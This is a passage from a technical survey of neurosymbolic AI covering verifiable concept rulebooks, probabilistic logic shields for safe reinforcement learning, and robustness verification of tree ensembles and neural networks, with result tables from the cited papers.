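Because the rulebook is fixed after training, a computer can check some properties for every possible input. For example, both apple rules include "not square", so the model can never classify something as an apple if its "square" concept is true, whichever rule the selector chooses. For larger rulebooks, Debot and colleagues translate the rules and the property into one logical formula and use a model checker to look for exceptions.

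Debot and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. With 12 concepts, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald, because every usable rule for wavy hair includes "not bald". For digit addition, they verified that no rule requires one image to show two different digits. These properties are modest, and they leave tests in safety-critical domains to future work.

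Such checks can prove that the model never predicts "apple" unless certain concepts are present, but they can rarely prove that it always predicts "apple" when those concepts are present. For a red, round object, the selector might choose the rule for apples that are not red, and the model would then not predict "apple".

The accuracy figures are averages over three runs:

| Task | Memory Reasoner | Deep Concept Reasoner | Decision tree on concepts | Neural network without concepts |
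|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.3 | 90.7 | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| Same, without the concepts "0" and "1" | 94.7 | 92.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Odd or even coloured digit | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 63.2 | 35.7 | 49.6 | 65.3 |
| Bird species | 60.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.1 | 67.3 | 83.2 | 88.7 |

The score for birds is the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50. A face counts as correct only if the model gets all three of its labels right. The Memory Reasoner came within about four points of the purely neural network on every task and beat it on sums. An ordinary decision tree did about as well when the concepts contained everything the task needed, as in the two complete digit tasks.

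### What the readable rules leave out

Without the concepts "0" and "1", a decision tree that sees only concepts can't tell those two digits apart, and its accuracy on sums drops to 77.6%. The Memory Reasoner still gets 94.7%. It passes on concepts only as true or false, so extra information can't leak through decimal values. The missing information must therefore come from the selector, the only other part that sees the images. The model's accuracy on celebrity faces also stayed high however many concepts Debot and colleagues removed.

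Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer for any image if the rulebook contains three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. To answer yes, the selector picks the rule that is always true. To answer no, it picks a rule that the predicted concepts violate. The model then becomes as accurate as an ordinary neural network and just as opaque. They acknowledge this and say that the model is only as interpretable as the rules it learns.

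The training term discourages such rules when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, the chosen rule need not resemble the input, so it explains very little. The rulebook describes part of the calculation faithfully, but even a sensible one shows only the possible grounds for a yes, not why the selector chose one rule over another.

The learned rules made sense in the experiments. In both complete digit tasks, the model found all the correct rules in every run, and it marked colour as irrelevant to whether a digit is odd. One of its rules classified a restaurant review as negative if none of the food, ambience or noise level was good. But all these datasets came with full concept labels, which are an expensive way to counter shortcuts.

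Without such labels, learning the rules makes shortcuts more common, because a model can get both the concepts and the rules wrong in ways that cancel out. In an example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model with the correct rule built in can swap odd and even digits and still answer correctly for the missing kind of pair, but a model that learned its own rule can answer incorrectly for that kind.

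Concept labels help less when the model learns its rules than when the rules are fixed, because the model can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule. If people can read the learned rules, an expert may notice the wrong one.

*CLMN* (2025) extends learned concept rules to text by adding them to a language model. One small network computes whether a concept counts for or against an answer, and another computes how much it matters. According to the paper, a classifier based on these rules alone would perform badly because it would not make full use of the model's other information about the text. If a classifier also uses that information, its rules can be readable and still leave out much of what determined the answer.

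## Probabilistic logic shields in reinforcement learning experiments

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives each available action a probability. Training by trial and error raises the probability of actions that bring more reward.

Some errors, such as driving a car into a wall, are too dangerous for an agent to learn from by making them. A classical shield checks every action the agent proposes against a safety rule. If the agent proposes to accelerate when a car is close ahead, the shield rejects the action and the agent has to propose another. The shield is separate from the neural network that computes the policy, so a proof about the shield holds regardless of what the network has learned.

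In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) describe two weaknesses of this approach. One is that a rejecting shield needs yes-or-no facts, but real sensors are noisy. In one of their examples, four sensors around the agent give probabilities of fire of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A rejecting shield has to round these to 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it treats a 40% chance of walking into a fire as no risk.

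The other weakness affects learning, even with perfect sensors. Suppose the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.9 and braking 0.1, and the shield always rejects accelerating. The car then brakes every time, but the usual training formula still uses 0.1 as the probability of braking. The standard convergence proofs require that every action the network might choose can occur during training. A rejecting shield violates this condition, so the agent may never learn the best policy.

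### Changing the odds of an action

Yang and colleagues, who worked at KU Leuven, replace rejection with a change in probabilities:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, π is the original policy and π⁺ is the shielded one. P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe. P_π(safe | s) is the average of this probability over all actions, weighted by how likely π is to choose each one. The shield makes actions that are safer than this average more likely and less safe actions less likely.

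A ProbLog program computes these values. A simplified version of their driving example has four lines:

```
0.5::act(accelerate); 0.5::act(other).
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- act(accelerate), obstacle(front).
safe :- not(crash).
```

The semicolon separates alternatives of which exactly one happens. One neural network supplies the action probabilities and another estimates from an image whether there is an obstacle. Accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28. If this is the only rule, every other action is completely safe:

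| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| anything else | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The products add up to 0.64, which is the policy's safety. Dividing each product by 0.64 gives the new probabilities. The shielded policy has a safety of 0.84.

The car still accelerates about one time in five, whereas a rejecting shield would round the obstacle's probability up to 1 and never let it accelerate. Probabilistic shielding can therefore be less cautious than rejection. It also sets no upper limit on risk. If every action had a 0.28 chance of being safe, the formula would leave the policy unchanged.

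### Two propositions and a training objective

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. The original policy's safety is the average safety of its actions, and the shielded policy's safety is the average of the squared action safeties divided by that average. The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so shielding never lowers safety. The proof holds whatever the network's weights, like the guarantee for the alarm with built-in rules.

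But "safe" in this proposition means safe according to the program, and the proposition covers only one decision at a time, so small risks can still add up over many steps. If each step is 99% safe and the risks are independent, an agent gets through 200 steps without an accident only about 13% of the time.

Their second proposition is that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in all states, so it does not apply when sensors are noisy. It holds because their method trains the shielded policy, so the agent acts according to the same policy that is used in the gradient formula. The proof relies on a standard policy gradient theorem, which generally ensures only a local optimum for neural networks.

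The training method is called the probabilistic logic policy gradient. It changes the weights in this direction:

E[ Σₜ ( Ψₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ) ) ]

Ψₜ is an estimate of how much reward followed the action at step *t*, and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The first term makes rewarding actions more likely. When the sensors are noisy, a dangerous action can slip through and happen to pay off, and this term would then encourage it. The second term counteracts this by rewarding policies that the program considers safe, with the number α setting its weight. (Yang and colleagues print a minus sign before α, but their stated aim is to maximise both reward and safety, which requires a plus.)

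The method thus uses the rule in both the architecture and the loss. As in DeepProbLog, the derivatives reach the network through the program's arithmetic circuit.

### Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15×15 grid and must not walk into fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car must follow a track without driving onto the grass. They compared an unshielded agent, one with a rejecting shield and one with the probabilistic shield. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, five times with different random seeds. These are the average numbers of violations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

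| Environment | No shield | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, with random slips | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
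| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that with perfect sensors, agents using the probabilistic shield committed 50.2% fewer violations than agents with no shield and 25.7% fewer than agents using the rejecting shield. With noisy sensors, the figures were 51.3% and 24.5%. These percentages appear to be percentage-point differences on a scale from 0 to 1, not relative reductions. The scores in the table give slightly smaller gaps, of 44 and 24 points with perfect sensors and 46 and 23 with noisy ones. The extra safety did not lower reward on average.

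Most of the probabilistic shield's lead over the rejecting shield comes from Car Racing, where the rejecting shield did 18 points worse than no shield with perfect sensors. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed or its grip on the road, so an action the rules mark as safe can still carry the car off the track. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent has to take slightly unsafe actions to learn this, which a rejecting shield prevents. In the other two environments, the probabilistic shield led by only about 7 points with perfect sensors.

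The results provide less evidence about noise than the motivation for the method suggests. The noisy sensors were neural networks that were more than 99% accurate, and on average the rejecting shield did no worse with them than with perfect sensors. Its weaker results therefore seem to come mostly from how it interferes with learning.

Both terms of the training objective seemed to help. With noisy sensors, violations were 15.5 points lower with both terms than with only the first, and 25.5 points lower than with only the second. But too much weight on safety reduced reward and increased violations. In the easier version of Stars with noisy sensors, raising the safety weight α from 1 to 5 cut the reward score from 0.74 to 0.17 and increased violations from 0.01 to 0.50.

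In Car Racing with perfect sensors, violations on the smoother track rose from 0.21 to 0.58 without the second term. This is puzzling because the shielded policy takes only actions that the rules mark as safe, so the term should be zero. With only five runs per agent, some of the differences between methods may be due to chance or to details of the software.

### The cost of looking ahead

A rule about the next step can't prevent an agent from walking into a dead end with a ghost behind it. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote shields for Pacman that look several steps ahead. The two-step program assumes that the agent moves once and then stands still, while the ghosts may move to any neighbouring cell. Each further step requires more sensors and a larger circuit:

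| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Reward score | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | no result | no result |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one made the agent much safer and increased its reward. But at four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, which is impractical for an agent that needs hundreds of thousands of them.

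### What "safe" refers to

Whoever writes a shield's program decides what counts as safe. Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* to make it easier to experiment with shields in MiniHack, a set of customisable dungeon games. Users can design a game, write a shield for it and train an agent, and others can try the results in a web demonstration. The toolkit makes shields easier to build but adds no evidence about how well they work.

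In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Amsterdam, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave shields to agents that play games with each other. They use "safe" for any behaviour a programmer wants. In the stag hunt, two players earn 5 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone receives a penalty. Hunting a hare always earns 2 points. Unshielded agents settled on hunting hares, while agents with a shield that marks hare hunting as unsafe always hunted the stag and earned 5 points each.

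They also built a version on a grid, where agents can harvest plants or meet up to hunt. They tried a weak shield, which requires cooperation only when both agents are near a stag, and a stronger one that requires it more generally:

| Shield | Stags per episode | Reward per episode | Average safety under the shield's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 14 | not measured |
| weak | 12.8 | 68 | 0.96 |
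| strong | 77.3 | 387 | 0.95 |

The two shielded pairs had about the same safety scores but behaved very differently, so a safety score means little unless the reader knows which rules it is based on. Rules can also make agents worse off. In another game, agents could cooperate by paying into a common pot that returned, on average, only half of what they paid. A shield that required cooperation made them pay anyway, and the agents' average reward fell as more of them had the shield. When agents shared the same neural networks, those without a shield began to cooperate too.

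Chatterji and Acar extend the first proposition of Yang and colleagues to several agents, each with its own shield. They point out that it guarantees greater safety only in expectation, not at every step.

A shield's safety also depends on the perception network, because a reasoning shortcut like the one in the ambulance example can make a shield fail even when its rules are perfect. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their sensor networks separately, on thousands of generated images, and keeping them fixed while the agent learned.

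According to *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026), defining in advance how images map to symbols often takes a lot of work and can be practically impossible. Their method learns this mapping while the agent explores, using only labels that show whether a step broke a rule. A compiled formula excludes impossible descriptions of an image, such as a sudoku cell that contains two numbers. The method then picks the most likely description and blocks every action whose conditions are not met.

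Han and colleagues report substantially fewer violations in four domains. But such labels allow reasoning shortcuts, and picking a single description discards the network's uncertainty, which Yang and colleagues wanted to keep.

### Shields for whole manoeuvres

A newer Leuven paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), extends the shield's lookahead without enlarging the circuit. It applies the shield to options, which are routines of several actions, such as driving to the next intersection. The agent chooses an option and carries it out until it ends.

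The safety of an option is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. If an option has ten steps and each is 98% safe, its safety is about 0.82. If the first nine steps are completely safe and the last one hits a pedestrian, the option's safety is 0. In the second case, a one-step shield would allow the first nine steps and intervene only at the last.

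Calculating an option's safety directly would require a model of how the environment behaves, so the method trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate that safety from experience. After each step, the critic's estimate for the agent's previous position moves towards the safety of the step just taken times the estimated safety of the rest of the option. If the option has ended, the second factor is 1. Over many trips, the danger at the end of a road lowers the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, until the option looks unsafe from its start. The ProbLog program only has to calculate the safety of single steps. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula as before.

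Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, there is exactly one correct set of safety values, and repeated calculation reaches it. The proof covers exact calculation in a known environment and does not bound the error of a neural critic that learns from experience.

They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each agent. On the larger map, the agent must always avoid a military zone. In about half of the episodes, it is also school time and pedestrians block the shortest route. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than an agent that used options without a shield, and 83% fewer than one that received an automatically adjusted penalty for violations. These two were the only other agents that consistently reached the goal. The agent with the one-step logic shield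 also had few violations on this map, but it never learned to complete the task.

The two logic shields can be compared more fairly on a smaller map, because both agents learned to reach the goal there. On this map, 30% of the time, the agent repeats its previous action instead of taking the one it chose, as if it had inertia. Compared with the one-step shield, the option shield had 75% fewer violations when its critic learned during training and 98% fewer when its critic was trained beforehand. The 98% figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because training the critic beforehand also requires experience, which could be dangerous to collect on a real street.

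Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, and they supplied the options themselves. The experiments therefore test planning with a correct description of danger and do not test the noisy perception that motivated the original shields. Both maps are grids with only four options, one for each direction. Ascari and colleagues name more realistic driving simulators as a next step.

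### Guaranteeing a probability

None of these logic shields can guarantee that an agent will crash in at most, for example, 5% of its trips. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that can, but they require a complete model of the environment. A Markov decision process (MDP) lists all states and actions, with the probability of every possible outcome.

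Even with this knowledge, Heck and colleagues prove that an ideal shield can't exist. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that always ends in disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. Whichever room the agent enters, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. It must therefore either block some policies within the limit or let through one that exceeds it.

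Their solution keeps the guarantee but gives the agent less freedom. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it expands the allowed set with each choice the agent proposed, provided that even the worst policy in the enlarged set would stay within the limit.

In a model of drone deliveries, an agent that ignored safety crashed 91% of the time. A classical shield prevented every crash but allowed only 16% of the agent's choices. With crashes limited to 20%, the new shield allowed 73% of the agent's choices and kept crashes at 19.7%. An older probabilistic shield, which limits how much risk each action may add, did not reliably keep the risk within the limit. In a power-management model with a limit of 1%, it let one agent reach the bad state 48% of the time. Heck and colleagues ran these experiments on only four models, but the guarantee is proven for any accurate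 model.

Which kind of shield to use depends on what people know. A ProbLog shield needs only rules about local dangers, and it makes each decision at least as safe, according to those rules, as it would be without the shield. A model-based shield limits the risk of a whole trip, but only if the model's probabilities are right. Neither shield requires verifying the policy network.

Some recent methods try to use less knowledge. *ProSh* (2025) learns a critic that estimates how unsafe the agent's behaviour will be, and keeps the agent within a safety budget plus a slack. The slack is the critic's error times γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the slack is 99 times the error, so it can allow a lot of unsafe behaviour even when the critic is fairly accurate.

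*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates as the agent collects data. This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the agent must try an action to gather data about it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that building an accurate model "remains a formidable challenge". Its tools automatically translate grid worlds into a language for probabilistic verification, with named formulas that a person can read and compare with the original. This works because a grid world, unlike a real street, already exists as a computer program.

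## Proving properties of trained models: tree ensembles, neural networks and neurosymbolic systems

A shield's guarantee holds whatever the network behind it has learned. Without a shield, anyone who wants a guarantee has to prove it about the trained model itself. Most research on such proofs concerns robustness to small changes in the input. Take a classifier *f*, an input *x* that it classifies correctly, and a distance ε. The question is whether there is an input *x*′ such that

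|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature *i*, and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

If there is, *x*′ is an adversarial example. If there is none, the classifier is robust at *x*. Trying many values of *x*′ may reveal an adversarial example but can't rule one out, because even a tiny region contains far too many inputs to test.

### Why exact answers are hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) showed that the problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles. Katz, Barrett and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) showed the same for neural networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. It also introduced a solver for such networks.

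Tree ensembles and neural networks are both hard to verify because both can encode a logic puzzle in which a list of conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", must all be true at once. For each condition, a small tree can output 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Subtracting a suitable constant from the sum of these outputs makes the ensemble's output positive only when every condition holds. If the starting input breaks a condition and ε is large enough for every feature to switch between true and false, an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. ReLU neurons can check conditions too, since 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A verifier that was fast on every model would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

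This is a statement about the worst case, and a trained model need not be anywhere near it.

### Two trees that cannot both be at their best

A small ensemble illustrates the difficulty. Tree A outputs −1 if *x* < 5 and +2 otherwise. Tree B outputs +2 if *x* < 3 and −1.5 otherwise. The ensemble adds the two values and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The task is to find the highest sum it can produce.

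Each tree's best leaf is worth 2, which suggests a maximum of 4. But tree A reaches its best leaf only if *x* is at least 5, and tree B only if *x* is below 3. Three combinations are possible:

| Input | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* < 3 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| 3 ≤ *x* < 5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| *x* ≥ 5 | +2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The true maximum is 1. The table can also be used to check robustness. At *x* = 4 the ensemble predicts "no", and changing *x* by at most 0.5 cannot alter that prediction, because every *x* between 3.5 and 4.5 gives −2.5. Increasing *x* by 1 does alter it, because *x* = 5 gives 0.5.

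With hundreds of trees, nobody can write out this table, since the number of compatible combinations grows exponentially. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced a KU Leuven program called Veritas that searches the combinations without listing them all. It picks one leaf per tree, in order, and only considers leaves that some input can reach together. For each partial choice it computes

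(sum of the leaves chosen so far) + (best leaf still compatible with them in each remaining tree)

This number is an upper bound on any value the partial choice can lead to. Veritas always continues with the partial choice that has the highest bound.

In the example, the search starts with a bound of 4. Choosing +2 in tree A leaves only −1.5 in tree B, for a bound of 0.5. Choosing −1 in tree A still allows +2 in tree B, for a bound of 1. Veritas therefore continues with −1 and adds +2, which gives a complete combination that sums to 1. The other open branches have bounds of 0.5 and −2.5, so the search can stop.

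On a large ensemble the search may run out of time or memory, but the highest remaining bound is still a valid upper bound on the ensemble's output. To get a lower bound too, Veritas at first gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. This favours nearly complete combinations, so the search soon reaches a real input, whose output is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas then gradually raises the weight, and the two bounds move closer together. These bounds are often enough to answer a robustness question. If the upper bound for "yes" drops below 0, no adversarial example exists, and if the lower bound rises above 0, Veritas has found one.

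### How fast Veritas is

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the method in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), which treats leaves as points in a graph and connects two leaves if the same input can reach both. A clique, or set of mutually connected leaves, that includes one leaf from every tree corresponds to a possible output. The method merges the trees in pairs and repeats this with the results. Each round tightens the bound on the output but is exponentially harder than the last, so in practice it stalls after a few rounds.

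The first test used handwritten digits and an ensemble with 50 trees of depth 5. For 1,260 combinations of an image and a wrong target digit, both programs searched for a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Each search narrowed down the distance in ten rounds of at most ten seconds each on a desktop computer. Veritas proved in 99% of the cases that its distance was the largest possible. It reached the same bound faster than the clique-based method in 98% of the rounds, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

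Questions about a small region are relatively easy because inputs in that region can't reach most leaves. Devos and colleagues therefore also generated 2,160 random questions for each of four other data sets, including some questions that left nearly every leaf reachable. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. Within 30 seconds, Veritas found exact answers three to five times as often as the older clique-based method. When it found none, the gap between its bounds was usually at most half of the upper bound. This gap is much smaller than with the clique-based method, but still too wide to answer many of the questions.

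The oldest exact method, from Kantchelian and colleagues, translates the ensemble into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gives it to a general-purpose solver. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, report times for this method and for Veritas on ten data sets. Each run was meant to cover 10,000 inputs, with a limit of six hours. Boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, while a random forest averages trees that were trained independently. Five of the data sets give an idea of the range:

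| Data set | Boosted trees, mixed-integer | Boosted trees, Veritas | Random forest, mixed-integer | Random forest, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype (forest types) | 7.7 min | 6 s | 5.6 h | 1.1 min |
| mnist (digits) | 20 min | 1.1 min | 2.7 h | 3.7 min |
| webspam | 24 min | 26 s | over 6 h | 12.5 min |
| vehicle | 2.4 h | 12 min | over 6 h | 44 min |
| miniboone (particle physics) | 2.7 h | 3.7 min | over 6 h | 3.0 h |

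On boosted trees, Veritas was between 12 and about 160 times faster than the mixed-integer program, but it only had to find an adversarial example within a fixed distance, whereas the mixed-integer program looked for the nearest one.

Cascioli and colleagues made both methods faster by using results from earlier searches. On the digit and web spam data, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their algorithm therefore identifies the features that the first few hundred attacks change, freezes the others at their current values and removes every branch that becomes unreachable. On average, it left 19% of the features unfrozen. Searching only the reduced trees was up to 36 times faster and missed about 6% of the adversarial examples that a full search would find.

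An adversarial example for the reduced trees also fools the full ensemble, because the cut branches don't affect either prediction. If the reduced search finds no adversarial example, one may still exist, because the attack may need to change one of the frozen features. A safer version of the algorithm runs the full search when this happens, which limits its speedup to about seven times. It always has to run the full search for a robust input, so the shortcut is more useful to attackers and testers than to people who want a proof of robustness.

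The same experiment suggests that these models are fragile. On boosted trees, the algorithm needed the full search only 8% of the time, so attacks on a few features succeeded in about 92% of cases at the distances Cascioli and colleagues chose. For random forests, such attacks succeeded in about 78% of cases. The times in the table therefore mostly reflect how long successful attacks took, rather than how long proofs took.

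Ensembles with more than two classes take extra steps to verify. Chen and colleagues take the trees for the correct class and those for one rival class, flip the sign of one group, and treat the result as a yes-or-no classifier. They repeat this for every rival and keep the smallest safe distance. For classifying the ten digits, this takes nine searches per image. Devos, Cascioli and Davis published a separate paper on multiclass ensembles in 2024.

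### Questions other than robustness

Veritas maximises the difference between the outputs for two inputs that satisfy conditions set by the user. This can be used to check robustness or fairness. In a fairness check, the two inputs describe people who differ only in sex or age. A large difference in output shows that the model treats them differently.

Devos and colleagues tried two other questions. They trained 100 trees to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, and asked which extra words would raise the prediction most. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised it by almost five orders of magnitude, which is a reason to doubt the model. The second model estimated a football team's chance of scoring within the next ten actions. Asked when a backward pass raises that chance, Veritas found a cut-back, a pass from near the goal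 line to a teammate further out, which a coach would recognise as sensible. The same method can therefore expose a flaw in a model or give some reason to trust it.

### Neural networks in the 2026 competition

A version of the two-tree problem also arises in neural network verification. Suppose a network computes *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for an input *x* between −1 and 1. The maximum of *y* is 1, because the two neurons are never active at the same time. Adding each neuron's separate maximum of 1 gives a looser bound of 2.

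Modern verifiers have two ways to close this gap. One is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a single number. On this range, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 1 because *x* cancels out. This method is called linear bound propagation, and graphics processors can do it for many neurons at once. The other way is branching, where the verifier splits the problem into a case where a neuron is active and one where it is not, and computes new bounds for each. Every split can double the number of cases, so verifiers need good bounds to keep the number of splits low.

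Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools combining linear bounds with branching did best again. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had also come first in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with a proof in 1,982 cases and a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied a lot between tasks:

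| Task | Learned numbers in the network | Share settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% of 18 problems |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 61.5% |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some problems for the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change, while the vision transformers are tiny but contain operations that are hard to bound. Even the largest network, with 138 million parameters, is very small next to a current language model, and the organisers of the transformer task had to shrink their networks to make verification feasible.

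Training can make a network easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained this way. One of them, for the small colour images of CIFAR-10, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that changing every pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels would not alter the correct answer. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 5% of the problems remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

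### Can people trust the verifier?

Verifiers may themselves have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and subtracts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. A second tool gave 94, and the winner gave one.

To catch such errors, Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from logic puzzles with known solutions, using much the same construction as in the hardness argument. The CIFAR-100 task also includes some images with adversarial examples for this purpose. The vision transformer task is less likely to expose false proofs, because its designers removed nearly all such images. On that task, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks,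 and this one has hardly any known counterexamples, so ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

Rounding is another problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. An input very close to the decision boundary can fall on either side, depending on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues made their rules stricter in 2026 but concede that no rule removes the problem. In the long run, they want tools to produce proofs that an independent program can check.

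This may become more pressing as AI writes more of the software. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, took second place with no wrong answers.

### Where trees are easier, and where they are not

In practice, tree ensembles are usually easier to verify than neural networks. A split compares one feature with one number, so a small ε makes most leaves unreachable. Once the leaves are fixed, the output is the sum of their values. In a network, every neuron can depend on every input, and small errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer. Veritas processed 10,000 digit images in about a minute without a graphics processor, while the competition allowed up to 100 seconds for a single CIFAR-100 image with a graphics processor. However, the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

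Tree ensembles lose this advantage when they contain many deep trees or when the property must be checked over a large region of inputs. Both methods in the table took much longer on random forests than on boosted trees, and the mixed-integer program did not finish within six hours for most data sets. A model that is easy to verify is also not necessarily robust. Kantchelian and colleagues found boosted trees even more susceptible to attack than neural networks, although adding adversarial examples during training made them much more robust.

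### Pushing bounds through a network and a circuit

A neurosymbolic model adds a calculation on top of the network, which makes some properties easier to prove. In the alarm model with built-in rules, a one-line proof shows that the alarm is at least as probable as a burglary. Debot and colleagues' learned rulebook can also be checked without analysing the network. A robustness proof, however, must first analyse the network, because the small change happens in the pixels.

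Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this for DeepProbLog-style models in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They come from the Greek research centre Demokritos and Imperial College London, and none lists a KU Leuven affiliation on the paper.

Suppose a network verifier has shown that, for every small change to the recordings, the burglary probability *b* stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and the earthquake probability *e* between 0.05 and 0.2. The alarm probability is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*. Such a formula is linear in each input when the others are fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur where every input is at one end of its range. Calculating the formula for the four combinations of endpoints shows that the alarm probability lies between 0.715 and 0.92.

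With *n* concepts there are 2ⁿ corners, and without a compiled circuit each corner needs its own weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact bounds is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means searching through exponentially many cases and solving a hard counting problem in each. Compiling the circuit once removes the need for a separate count at each corner, but searching through the corners remains NP-hard.

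They avoid the search by sending intervals through the circuit. In the example, 1 − *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying by *e* gives 0.005 to 0.06, and adding *b* gives 0.705 to 0.96. This range is a little too wide, because the calculation ignores that *b* and 1 − *b* cannot both be high. But it always contains the true range, so if the alarm rings whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, the lower bound of 0.705 proves that it will ring.

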